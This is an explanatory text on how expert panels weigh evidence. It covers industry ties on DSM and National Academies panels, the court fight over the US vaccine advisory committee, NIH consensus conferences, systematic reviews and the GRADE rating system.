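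The exception for "unavoidable" conflicts applies only when the Academies have failed to find anyone else with the necessary expertise who is available and has no conflict. They must then disclose the conflict when they form the committee and again in its report. How often the exception applies will depend partly on how widely the staff search.

An intellectual conflict involves a stake other than money. A researcher who has defended a theory for 20 years may lose standing if a panel rejects it. The Academies don't exclude people for this reason, but members must disclose any publication or public statement from the past five years that takes a position on a central issue.

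A point of view differs from an intellectual conflict, since someone can hold a strong opinion without having much to lose by changing it. The Academies allow people with strong opinions to serve, including those close to a group that has campaigned on the subject, as long as they remain open to changing their minds. In practice it is hard to tell an intellectual conflict from a strong opinion, and the Academies handle both through disclosure and balance. A stricter rule would exclude most of the people who have worked on a contested question.

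### How common ties are

Financial ties are common on medical panels. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), published by the American Psychiatric Association, sets the criteria that US psychiatrists use for diagnosis and affects insurance claims and court cases. *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) found that 69% of the task force for the fifth edition had ties to the drug industry, up from 57% for the fourth. The real increase may be smaller, because the Association only made disclosure compulsory between the two editions, and some ties among members working on the fourth may never have come to light.

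Ties were most common on the panels for conditions that doctors treat mainly with drugs. All seven members of the sleep disorders panel had them, as did 10 of the 12 members of the panel on psychotic disorders. The disclosures were also vague. Members could list fees as "honoraria" without saying that they belonged to a speakers' bureau, an arrangement in which a company pays doctors to give talks about its products and often controls the content. None of the 141 panel members declared belonging to one, but Cosgrove and Krimsky found that 15% had disclosed elsewhere that they were on a drug company's speakers' bureau or advisory board.

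For the 2022 revision, DSM-5-TR, researchers no longer had to rely on members' declarations. *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (Davis, Diianni and colleagues, 2024) used Open Payments, a US government database of companies' payments to doctors. Of the 168 people who worked on the revision, 92 were US-based physicians and so could appear in the database. Companies paid 55 of these physicians (60%) a total of $14.2 million between 2016 and 2019.

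According to BMJ Group's *Panel members for new psychiatric 'bible' received over $14m from industry*, research funding made up 70% of the money, and the most common type of payment was for food and drink. The remaining 30% averages about $78,000 for each paid physician over four years, though companies are unlikely to have spread it evenly. Two of the six US physicians on the task force had received payments, one of $196 and the other of $793. The headline rate of 60% therefore combines people who accepted a few meals with people who received large sums.

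Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, examined panels that set the threshold for diagnosing a disease. Lowering it can turn millions of healthy people into patients, which expands the market for drugs. The study covered 16 publications containing the most recent decisions on 14 common conditions in the US. Ten widened the definition of a disease, one narrowed it and five had an unclear effect. None rigorously assessed the harm that a wider definition might do.

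Among the 14 panels that published disclosures, an average of 75% of members had industry ties. People with ties chaired 12 of these panels, and the typical member with ties was linked to seven companies. One of the panels created the category of "pre-hypertension", for blood pressure slightly below the level that counts as high. Three companies that sold drugs for high blood pressure each had ties to eight of that panel's 11 members.

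### Disputes at the National Academies

The National Academies and outside auditors have reported very different rates of conflicts of interest among the Academies' experts. The Academies used about 5,500 experts in 2016 and identified relevant conflicts in only 14 of them, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education (2017). *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at The National Academies* (Goozner and Maudlin, 2006), an audit for a consumer advocacy group, found direct ties among 56 of 320 members (18%) on 21 committees. The auditors counted any financial tie to a relevant company or industry in the previous five years, while the Academies counted only current ones. The audit also identified 66 members with a record of pro-industry positions, compared with nine who worked for or were closely linked to environmental or public interest groups.

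Three reports have drawn particular criticism. In 2011 an Academies panel argued for wider access to pain relief while opioid abuse was rising. Nine of its 19 members had ties to makers of narcotic painkillers within three years of working on the study, according to press reports cited by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, in a letter to the Academies' president.

In 2016 a US National Academies panel of 20 found no evidence that genetically engineered crops had caused environmental or safety problems. Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab, of the advocacy group Food and Water Watch, reported that at least six members had financial conflicts, such as research grants or patentable discoveries, that the panel's report did not mention. They found no members with significant links to groups sceptical of the crops. The Academies replied that Krimsky and Schwab had applied stricter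 measures than the Academies' own policy. Krimsky and Schwab also pointed out that Monsanto, DuPont and Dow had each given the Academies between $1 million and $5 million.

The third dispute was about drugs that companies sell in vials too large for one dose, so that patients and insurers pay for medicine that hospitals throw away. In 2021 an Academies committee advised Congress not to make companies refund the cost. POGO found that seven of the 14 members had current or past ties to drug companies that the report did not disclose. Two others had conflicts that the Academies had disclosed as unavoidable. One of the seven was working at the time as an $875-an-hour expert witness for Merck, which sells drugs in oversized vials.

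The Academies have tightened their rules in response to such complaints. Since 2017 their reports have listed members' conflicts, which previously appeared only on a website. A new policy in September 2021 required members to disclose relevant ties from the past five years. POGO still considers the rules too weak, because past ties don't disqualify anyone and a member can own shares in any number of companies, with almost $15,000 in each.

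The critics showed that members had ties, but not that the ties affected the reports. Goozner and Maudlin did not evaluate the quality of any report, and the 2016 findings on the safety of engineered crops agree with those of most other scientific bodies that have looked at the question.

### Whether ties change conclusions

A high rate of ties would not by itself show that a panel is biased. Companies and assessment bodies both seek out leading specialists, so company advisers and panel members would overlap even if payments had no effect on anyone's judgement. To detect bias, researchers need to compare panels with and without ties.

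Moynihan and colleagues did not compare how often panels with more and fewer industry ties widened disease definitions, and their data don't show an obvious pattern. On the only panel that narrowed a definition, which dealt with anaemia in kidney disease, 15 of 17 members had industry ties. Among the panels with ties to several companies, the three with the lowest proportions of members with ties (49%, 56% and 57%) all widened their definitions. There are too few panels to rule out an effect, but the study is weak evidence that ties caused the widening.

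The best available comparison is a systematic review, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020), which combined studies of whether documents by authors with financial conflicts more often favoured a drug or device. It appeared in the *BMJ* and as a review by Cochrane, which specialises in systematic reviews of medical evidence. A relative risk above 1 means documents by conflicted authors were more often favourable.

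| Type of document | Number of documents | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

For guidelines, the estimate means that if half of the panels without conflicts recommended a drug, about 63% of the panels with conflicts would. But the interval includes 1 (no difference), and the data are compatible with anything from slightly fewer favourable recommendations to 69% more. Only the combined figure has an interval that excludes 1. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and it mixes the work of panels with editorials and other articles by individual authors.

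Nejstgaard and colleagues also found a risk of confounding in 15 of their 21 studies, meaning that the documents could differ in ways other than their authors' conflicts. Suppose a company develops a very good drug and hires many specialists to test it. Even if everyone making recommendations is impartial, the drug will get favourable ones, and many of the people recommending it will have ties to the company.

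Poor disclosure could bias the results in the opposite direction. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines and found that 53% of the authors had conflicts, but only one guideline included a disclosure statement. A study that relied on such statements would count many conflicted panels as free of conflicts, which would tend to hide any effect.

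Industry ties seem more likely to have a modest effect on recommendations than none, but the evidence doesn't establish how large the effect is or whether payments cause it. Companies may prefer to hire experts who already like their products. A panel made up largely of those experts would lean towards the products even if the payments changed nobody's mind.

There is even less evidence about other kinds of interest. The review found one relevant study, of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval for that ratio (0.92 to 4.77) includes no difference. Radiologists may favour screening because it brings work to their specialty, they know more about it, or they see the cancers it finds.

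### Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

Disclosure is the mildest remedy, because it lets a panel keep all its experts. However, it did not reduce the proportion of DSM panel members with ties. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, drew attention to research suggesting that disclosure can also make bias worse. In one such experiment, published by Daylian Cain and colleagues in 2005, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were high. Advisers who had disclosed this incentive exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Readers of a guideline have a similar difficulty, since they may learn that nine of its 11 authors have ties without learning which recommendations to trust less.

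Under a recusal rule, members leave the discussion and don't vote when the panel considers a product in which they have an interest. This works well for a committee that votes on one product at a time, but it is much harder to apply to a long report with a connected argument, because a member's views on one chapter can affect the rest.

Some organisations also limit how many members may have conflicts, or require a chair without any, as the Institute of Medicine recommended in 2011. They don't always follow their own rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* identified 41 organisations that required most guideline committee members to be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had issued a guideline in which most members disclosed ties to biomedical companies, though some of those ties may not have counted as conflicts under the organisation's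 policy.

Cosgrove and Krimsky would go further and adopt a presumption against appointing anyone with a financial conflict to a DSM panel. If the panel can't find an independent expert on a subject, people with ties could advise it but would have no say in the decision. Davis and colleagues repeat the proposal. National Academies committees could adopt it fairly easily because they already hear from outside experts in open meetings. But those experts need to disclose their ties too. The drug-waste committee relied heavily on a presentation by a Harvard professor whose programme received some of its funding from drug companies, and according to POGO the report did not mention this.

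The usual objection to excluding experts with conflicts of interest is that it removes the people who know the most. Someone who has run a trial may know about problems that never appeared in the published paper, and can correct a colleague's misreading during the discussion, which a witness who testifies and then leaves can't do. The objection is strongest in small fields, or where companies employ many of the leading researchers, as in AI alignment.

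The argument that experts without industry ties are too scarce is less convincing for common medical conditions. About 40% of the US physicians who worked on DSM-5-TR had received no industry payments. Panels could also distinguish between kinds of tie. A grant to run a trial is often a sign of expertise, while a fee for promoting a drug is little evidence of what the recipient knows. A sensible approach would be to exclude people with speaking fees or shares first, and to manage research funding through recusal where possible. Cosgrove and Krimsky would object, since they argue that even an unrestricted grant can make a researcher feel obliged to the company.

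### The US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an anti-vaccine activist before he took office, dismissed all 17 members. AJMC, a medical news outlet, reported that he presented this as a way to restore public trust in vaccine policy. At his confirmation hearing earlier that year, he had said that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts of interest.

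Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, traced the 97% figure to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. They found that the average share of voting members at each meeting who had reported a conflict fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024, or less than one person per meeting. Most conflicts involved research funding. Since 2016, fewer than 1% of members have reported conflicts involving personal income, such as consulting fees or shares.

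These figures depend on members reporting their ties honestly. They may also overstate the problem, because the CDC's records include past relationships and some that the agency might not regard as conflicts. Of the 17 people Kennedy dismissed, only one had reported a potential conflict, according to Think Global Health. She was a specialist in children's infectious diseases who had conducted vaccine trials, and under the committee's recusal rule she had stayed out of its discussions and decisions on vaccines related to her research.

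Kennedy chose the replacements himself, including critics of vaccines, according to the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute where two of the study's authors work. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had failed to meet the balance requirement of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law that the Energy Department broke with its climate group. Murphy described Kennedy's picks as "distinctly unqualified", according to Raymond (2026) in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*.

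Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving. He also set aside the new committee's votes, including one to weaken the recommendation that newborns receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and blocked a CDC decision to recommend fewer routine childhood vaccinations. The administration appealed only the order blocking the appointees.

At a hearing in Boston on 6 October 2026, the government's lawyer argued that the order prevented the committee from meeting, since a court might block any new members too. Some of the three appeals judges also had doubts about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained in it why the law allowed him to block the appointees. The medical groups' lawyer asked the court to keep the order in place to protect public health. The committee had not met since the March ruling. It had cancelled two meetings and seemed likely to cancel a third, planned for later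 in October.

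## From medical consensus conferences to systematic reviews

Even a panel without conflicts of interest can misjudge the evidence if its members have too little time to read it or hear only part of it. Doctors learned this partly from the consensus conferences that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held from 1977 to 2013. At the early conferences, panels relied heavily on specialists to tell them what the research showed. Guideline panels now usually start from a systematic review, largely because researchers checked how well specialists had summarised their own fields.

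### A statement in three days

Planning a conference usually took 12 to 15 months, according to Baratz in *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program* (1990). A committee of NIH staff and outside experts wrote four to six questions, typically about a treatment's benefits and risks, which patients should get it, and what researchers should study next. It also nominated the speakers and the panel.

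NIH staff searched the literature to make sure no panellist had published a position on the topic. Some earlier panels had equal numbers of advocates from each side, but they tended to get stuck in argument. NIH later compared the conferences to a court, with the panel as the jury. The speakers were more like expert witnesses, and many held strong views. Panellists received a literature search about three months before the conference and summaries of the talks about a month before.

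For the first day and a half, specialists spoke for 15 to 30 minutes each and took questions from the panel and an audience of 200 to 1,100 people. The panel then met in private to finish its statement, sometimes working into the early hours. On the third morning the chair read the draft aloud and the audience suggested changes. The panel revised the text and presented its conclusions to the press that afternoon. Panel members then had two weeks to request further changes, which were mostly about style.

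This was more open than a National Academies study, since anyone in the room could challenge the draft before publication. But the preset questions could leave out what people most wanted to know. For a conference on Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal childhood illness, the planners did not ask whether aspirin was linked to it, because they thought scientists could not yet answer the question. The panel added a short passage on aspirin after the audience and some panellists raised concerns. Within a year the Centers for Disease Control made a fairly definitive statement about the link.

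Politics also affected the choice of topics. In 1980 NIH staff judged that liver transplantation was still largely experimental, which should have made it a poor subject for a conference. NIH held one in 1983 anyway, after heavy press coverage and pressure from Congress. Insurers were unlikely to pay for the operation if the panel called it experimental, but the panel's statement did not cover who should pay.

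### Criticism, and the effect on doctors

In 1990 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the National Academies, reviewed the programme at NIH's request. Its report, *Consensus Development at the NIH*, lists critics' complaints that some panels had received incomplete or misrepresented data and that some had made recommendations without supporting evidence. Critics also thought that the night sessions led to hurried conclusions and that a few vocal members could dominate. Only two statements had ever included a minority opinion.

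In 1985, the panel at a conference on breast cancer favoured drug treatment after surgery. Baratz describes how researchers re-examined five papers the panel had used, found faults in the statistics or the conduct of the trials, and no longer trusted the papers' positive findings. Larger analyses later confirmed that the treatment saves lives, so the panel seems to have reached a sound conclusion without examining its evidence closely enough. Critics of the 1984 conference on cholesterol made a similar complaint about its use of trials.

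The committee wanted NIH to have the available trials combined statistically before each conference and to grade the evidence by quality. It also wanted each panel to define "consensus" in advance and print the definition in its statement. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Recommendations for Program Function*, readers might want to know whether a statement reflected near-unanimity or an average of very different opinions. The committee suggested that one panellist could act as devil's advocate. It also reported its own disagreement over whether a panel's chair should help plan the conference.

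The committee also thought the conferences were too narrow. Only five of 84 questions at conferences from 1980 to 1982 had dealt with economics, law or ethics. The Institute of Medicine's *Recommendations for Program Structure* advised NIH to cover these subjects and, if money was short, to hold fewer conferences.

In *Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment* (Kanouse, Brook and colleagues, 1989), the research organisation RAND examined how the programme's conferences affected doctors' knowledge, attitudes and practice. It checked hospital records, rather than relying on doctors' own accounts, to see whether treatment had changed. According to a Columbia University lecture, the programme had moderate success in reaching the right doctors but mostly failed to change their practice. One possible reason is that some doctors were already doing what the panel recommended. RAND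 advised NIH to check for this before choosing a topic.

NIH eventually adopted the committee's main proposal. NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program* describes the later format, in which an outside centre carried out a systematic review and sent it to the panel about six weeks before the conference. Three of the roughly 21 speakers presented the review. Having the review improved the conferences but probably also made it easier for other organisations to take over their role, because any competent panel could work from such a review. NIH's successor programme, Pathways to Prevention, identifies research gaps.

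### What the heart-attack experts missed

For a long time, medical journals did not ask expert reviewers how they had reached their conclusions. In the James Lind Library's *The dependence of medical practitioners on medical reviews*, a former editor of a leading US journal recalls that editors saw no need to.

In 1992 Elliott Antman and colleagues compared the heart attack treatments that experts had recommended in 30 years of textbook chapters and review articles with the trial results available at the time. They found that the experts' advice could be badly wrong.

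They made the comparison using cumulative meta-analysis. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into an average that gives more weight to the more precise trials. In the cumulative version, researchers add the trials in date order and recalculate the average after each one, to see when the combined evidence first became strong enough to show that a treatment worked.

Streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks, is the standard example. Researchers ran 33 trials of it between 1959 and 1988. In 25 of them, fewer patients died with the drug than without it, but the difference was statistically significant in only six (Mulrow 1994, *Rationale for systematic reviews*). An expert reading the trials one at a time could easily have thought the evidence was mixed.

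The combined results were much clearer. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) found that eight trials with 2,432 patients were enough to show a benefit from streptokinase by 1973. The odds of dying were 26% lower with the drug (95% confidence interval 8% to 41%). Another 25 trials enrolled 34,542 more patients and hardly changed the estimate. Many of those patients were in comparison groups and did not get the drug.

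According to the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, fewer than half of the experts recommended clot-dissolving drugs, even for particular groups of patients, until 13 years after trials could have shown their benefit. For antiplatelet drugs, which help prevent clots, the delay was 10 years. In 1987 the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still said that the benefits of clot-dissolving treatment were unproven, five years after a systematic review found that it reduced deaths.

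The length of the delay depends on how much evidence one demands. *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) puts the delay for streptokinase at 10 years, because it counts from 1977, when the combined result passed a stricter statistical test.

Experts made the opposite mistake with lidocaine, which doctors gave to heart-attack patients to prevent ventricular fibrillation, a disturbance of the heartbeat that can kill within minutes. DeSilva (1981) traced its acceptance to a study without a control group. Randomised trials began around 1970. By 1990 there were 15, which together showed no reduction in deaths, but most expert reviews still recommended the drug. The systematic review *Prophylactic lidocaine for myocardial infarction* (2015) covered 18 studies with 11,727 participants and again found no significant difference in deaths.

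The experts' slowness to accept clot-dissolving drugs is easier to defend. The first large trial did not appear until 1986, according to *Historical account of reperfusion therapy and the development of cardioprotection beyond reperfusion*, and most of the experts accepted the drugs at about that time. They may have been waiting for one large trial because they did not trust a collection of small ones.

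The magnesium trials suggest that this distrust was reasonable. By 1990 seven small trials of magnesium for heart attacks had together shown a large fall in deaths, and Mulrow listed it among the effective treatments that experts recommended too rarely. In 1995 a trial with about 58,000 patients found no benefit. Small trials are more likely to be published if their results are impressive, so an average of the published trials can be badly wrong. Each recalculation in a cumulative analysis also gives a fluke another chance to look significant.

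Waiting for a large trial therefore led to avoidable deaths with streptokinase, but it also kept doctors from adopting magnesium, which was useless. The wait for large trials doesn't excuse the advice on lidocaine, which good trial evidence never supported.

### How a systematic review works

The 1992 findings helped make the case for Cochrane, which researchers founded in 1993. A systematic review usually has six steps, and Cochrane's review of lidocaine is a good example.

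1. **Write a protocol.** The reviewers define the question, the patients, the treatments and the outcomes before they look at the results. This makes it harder to choose whichever outcome gives the most interesting answer.
2. **Search.** For *Prophylactic lidocaine for myocardial infarction*, the reviewers searched several databases, one of them back to 1946. They accepted studies in any language and went through the reference lists of the papers they included.
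3. **Select.** They kept only randomised trials. Two people normally do this independently and settle any disagreements.
4. **Extract the data and look for bias.** The reviewers record each trial's results and check, for example, whether doctors could have influenced which patients got the drug. The lidocaine team did this in duplicate too.
5. **Combine the results.** If the trials are similar enough, the reviewers do a meta-analysis. If not, they describe the results and try to explain the differences.
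6. **Report the findings.** Many reviewers also rate how certain the evidence is, often with a system called GRADE.

Other people can repeat the steps of a systematic review and see where they disagree, which they could not do with a traditional expert review. But it leaves several important decisions to somebody else.

The method of systematic review doesn't determine which outcomes matter most. In an early analysis of the lidocaine trials, the drug cut the odds of ventricular fibrillation by about a third. The odds of early death were about a third higher, though that could have been due to chance. A review of fibrillation alone would have made lidocaine seem a success. Giving more weight to deaths is an easy choice, but the choice is much harder when a treatment relieves pain and slightly raises the risk of a stroke. Reviewers can estimate both effects, but somebody still has to decide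 whether the relief is worth the risk, and patients may reasonably differ.

Reviewers also can't fill gaps in the research. The early lidocaine trials recorded so few deaths that even their combined results could not show whether the drug helped or harmed patients. Unpublished trials are a worse problem because reviewers may not know they exist. Chalmers (2007) describes a trial of lorcainide, another drug for abnormal heart rhythms, in which nine patients died on the drug and one on the placebo. The researchers ran the trial around 1980 but didn't publish it until 13 years later. In the meantime, doctors went on prescribing similar drugs, some of which turned out to increase deaths.

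### Whether panels agree on the same evidence

Panels that start from the same systematic review often reach different recommendations. SGEM (2021), an emergency medicine podcast, discussed a website that had published verdicts from three groups of authors on clot-dissolving drugs for strokes. The first group saw no benefit. The second concluded that the benefits of one such drug, alteplase, outweighed its harms, although no relevant trials had appeared in between and both groups had examined essentially the same data. The third called the balance of benefit and harm unclear. Guideline panels have disagreed in a similar way. Most major stroke guidelines supported giving alteplase up to 4.5 hours after a stroke began, while several emergency medicine associations did not recommend it.

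Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed the appropriateness method in the 1980s, and it gives better evidence than these examples of how common such disagreement is. A panel, usually of nine doctors, receives a review of the literature and a long list of possible patients, each with a particular combination of symptoms and test results. Every member privately rates, from 1 to 9, how far the benefits of a procedure would outweigh the harms for each patient, ignoring cost. The panel then meets, discusses the ratings and rates everything again. A procedure counts as appropriate for a patient if the median rating is 7 or more and the members don't disagree too widely. Because members don't have to reach agreement, researchers can measure how much they agree.

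In 1998 Paul Shekelle and colleagues reported a direct test of the method in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They set up three separate panels on operations to restore blood flow to the heart, and another three on hysterectomy. Any two heart panels agreed about whether an operation was inappropriate in 94 to 96% of cases, while any two hysterectomy panels agreed in 70 to 88%.

These percentages overstate how well the panels agreed, because panels that rarely call anything inappropriate will agree most of the time by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was only about 0.5 for both procedures. When Shekelle and colleagues applied the panels' ratings to real patients, the share of operations that counted as inappropriate could double depending on which panel's ratings they used. The heart panels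 agreed much better about which patients needed an operation, with a kappa of 0.83.

Who sits on the panel also affects its conclusions. In a 1992 study of surgery to clear the arteries in the neck, Lucian Leape and colleagues found that an all-surgeon panel approved of more operations than a panel from several specialties. In the 1980s a British panel judged many more heart procedures inappropriate than an American panel did for the same patients. Surgeons may know more about the operation, and British doctors were used to a health service with less money, so neither difference proves that one side was wrong. But a reader who sees only one panel's recommendation can't tell how much of it comes from the evidence and how much from the choice of members.

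### The 2011 standards

The Institute of Medicine tried to combine the strengths of reviews and panels in two 2011 reports, one on systematic reviews and the other on guidelines. It defined guidelines as recommendations based on a systematic review and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. An organisation that only gathers experts and publishes their advice does not produce guidelines in this sense.

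The report on guidelines set eight standards, which cover openness about methods and funding, conflicts of interest, the make-up of the panel, its work with the review team, the rating of evidence and recommendations, clear wording, outside review, and updating. The panel should include patients as well as specialists and experts on research methods. It should discuss the scope of the review with the review team, so that the team looks for the outcomes the panel needs. For each recommendation, the panel should explain its reasoning, including any role of values or opinion, and describe disagreements among its members. NIH's critics had asked for much of this in 1990.

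Compliance was low at first. In 2012 Justin Kung and colleagues scored 114 guidelines from a US government database on 18 requirements drawn from the standards, and the typical guideline met eight. Many of the organisations had written their guidelines before the standards came out, so this is better evidence of the problem than of the response to it.

More recent evidence is patchy. Yaria and colleagues (2021) reviewed stroke guidelines and found that fewer than a quarter had detailed plans for carrying out the advice or considered social and economic conditions. Guidelines from low- and middle-income countries were less often transparent than those from rich ones. Conflicts of interest remain a problem, even for organisations with strict rules.

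The standards are voluntary, and the Institute of Medicine could not enforce them. The government database came closest to enforcing them, because from 2014 it accepted only guidelines based on a systematic review. It closed in 2018 when its federal funding ran out.

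## GRADE and the formal rating of medical evidence

The 2011 standards asked guideline panels to rate both their evidence and their recommendations. Many panels do this with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a set of rules that an international group of researchers has been developing since 2000. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it in 2007, and Cochrane recommends it for its reviews. *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence*, which applies GRADE to animal studies, describes it as the most widely used method of its kind.

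GRADE separates two judgements that experts used to make together. Reviewers rate how certain the evidence is, and a panel then decides how strongly to recommend the treatment. A panel can be sure that a drug works and still recommend it only weakly, for instance because many patients would find the side effects worse than the illness.

### How reviewers rate the evidence

Reviewers rate each outcome separately, because the same trials can be good evidence on one outcome and poor evidence on another. For example, knowing which treatment they received may affect how much pain patients report, but it won't affect the count of deaths.

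GRADE has four levels of certainty. The definitions below come from *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, the protocol of a group that writes dietary guidelines. The suggested wording comes from *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), part of a series that restates the system more simply.

| Certainty | What it means | How to report a benefit |
|---|---|---|
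| High | The true effect is close to the estimate | The treatment has a benefit |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different | The treatment likely has a benefit |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | The treatment may have a benefit |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different | We are very uncertain whether it has a benefit |

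Unlike the IPCC's likelihood terms, "likely" has no numerical probability attached to it here.

Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of high, and evidence from observational studies starts with a rating of low. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so the groups should otherwise be similar. In an observational study, people who take a vitamin may also smoke less and exercise more. Researchers can adjust for smoking and exercise, but not for differences they didn't measure.

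Reviewers then look for five problems. Each can lower the rating by one level, and sometimes by two.

- Risk of bias: flaws in the studies may have distorted the results. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, advise lowering the rating if flawed studies dominate the average. If there is enough evidence from sound studies and it gives a different answer, reviewers should use only the sound studies and leave the rating alone. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, the flawed trials suggested that patients left hospital 4.4 days earlier, but the sound ones suggested one day.
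- Inconsistency: the studies disagree, and none of the explanations that the reviewers proposed in advance accounts for it.
- Indirectness: the studies looked at different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question. They may have measured cholesterol, for example, when the panel wants to know about heart attacks.
- Imprecision: the confidence interval is so wide that its two ends would lead to different conclusions.
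- Publication bias: unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished. US regulators judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials to be positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared as if they were positive.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence. In its account of its methods, WHO lists three reasons for doing so, one of which is a large effect. Reviewers consider raising the rating by one level if the relative risk is above 2 or below 0.5, and by two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2, because unmeasured differences between the groups are unlikely to explain so large an effect. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which would raise the rating of that evidence from low to moderate.

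Another reason is a dose-response relationship, where larger doses go with larger effects. This can mislead, as when several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. Heavier smokers drank more coffee, and smoking was the cause. The remaining reason applies when any leftover bias would have hidden the effect, as when doctors gave a drug to their sickest patients and those patients still did better.

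### A worked example

This example is invented. Suppose several randomised trials have tested a drug to prevent strokes. Without the drug, 40 in every 1,000 patients have a stroke. The combined relative risk with the drug is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 1.08. Reviewers multiply the risk without the drug by each of these figures:

- 40 × 0.75 = 30, or 10 fewer strokes per 1,000 patients
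- 40 × 0.52 = 20.8, or about 19 fewer
- 40 × 1.08 = 43.2, or about 3 more

The reviewers also need to choose a threshold. They can ask whether the drug has any effect, or whether its effect is large enough for patients to care about. Suppose they choose the second question and set the threshold at 5 fewer strokes per 1,000. The best estimate is 10 fewer, which is past the threshold, so they rate how certain they are that the drug has an important benefit.

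The evidence starts with a high rating because it comes from randomised trials. The interval runs from 19 fewer strokes, an important benefit, to 3 more, which is no benefit, so the reviewers lower the rating to moderate for imprecision. They lower it by one level rather than two because the interval stops short of an important harm, which would be 5 more strokes.

Now suppose that some trials found that strokes fell by half while others found a slight increase, and that their confidence intervals barely overlap. The reviewers had suspected that higher doses would work better, but the dose doesn't explain the difference. They lower the rating again for inconsistency, this time to low. They would then write that the drug may have an important benefit.

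Other reviewers could reasonably reach a different rating. If the threshold were 2 strokes per 1,000, the interval would include both an important benefit and an important harm, and reviewers would usually lower the rating two levels for imprecision alone. If the threshold were 12, the best estimate would fall below it, and reviewers would be rating their certainty that the drug makes little or no difference. The two downgrades may also overlap, because some methods of combining trials widen the interval when the trials disagree. The same disagreement can then lower the rating twice.

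### From a rating to a recommendation

A panel makes a strong recommendation when the good consequences of a treatment clearly outweigh the bad, and a conditional (or weak) one when the balance is less clear. A strong recommendation implies that nearly all patients should have the treatment. With a conditional one, doctors should expect well-informed patients to make different choices.

According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a panel first considers the benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and what patients value. It then considers cost, feasibility, acceptability and fairness, which matter most when the panel is advising a whole health system. In general, only evidence of high or moderate certainty justifies a strong recommendation.

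If the invented stroke drug is cheap, has mild side effects and is taken as one pill a day, the panel could make a conditional recommendation to use it. If it costs thousands of pounds a year, a panel advising a health service might make a conditional recommendation against it, because the money could do more good elsewhere.

Suppose instead that good evidence shows the drug causes serious bleeding in 20 of every 1,000 patients. The panel could then make a strong recommendation against it, even though its evidence on strokes is weak. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, list this combination of uncertain benefit and certain harm among five situations in which GRADE allows strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence. The others are:

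- The patient's life is in danger and the treatment might help.
- Two treatments seem equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper.
- Two treatments are known to be equally good, and one may be riskier or more expensive.
- The treatment might cause catastrophic harm.

WHO relied on the first of these when it strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for avian influenza. The evidence came from seasonal flu, but avian flu killed many of the people who caught it, and doctors had no effective alternative.

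### Do two raters reach the same answer?

GRADE requires so many judgements that two careful people could easily disagree. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) tested this on three of their own systematic reviews, with two experienced reviewers rating each one independently. The table gives kappa, the measure that Shekelle and colleagues used to correct for chance agreement. Where kappa could not be calculated because one rater gave every item the same answer, the table shows the percentage of ratings that matched.

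| | Bronchiolitis | Rotator cuff tears | Pain after hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 51 | 24 | 36 |
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall certainty | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

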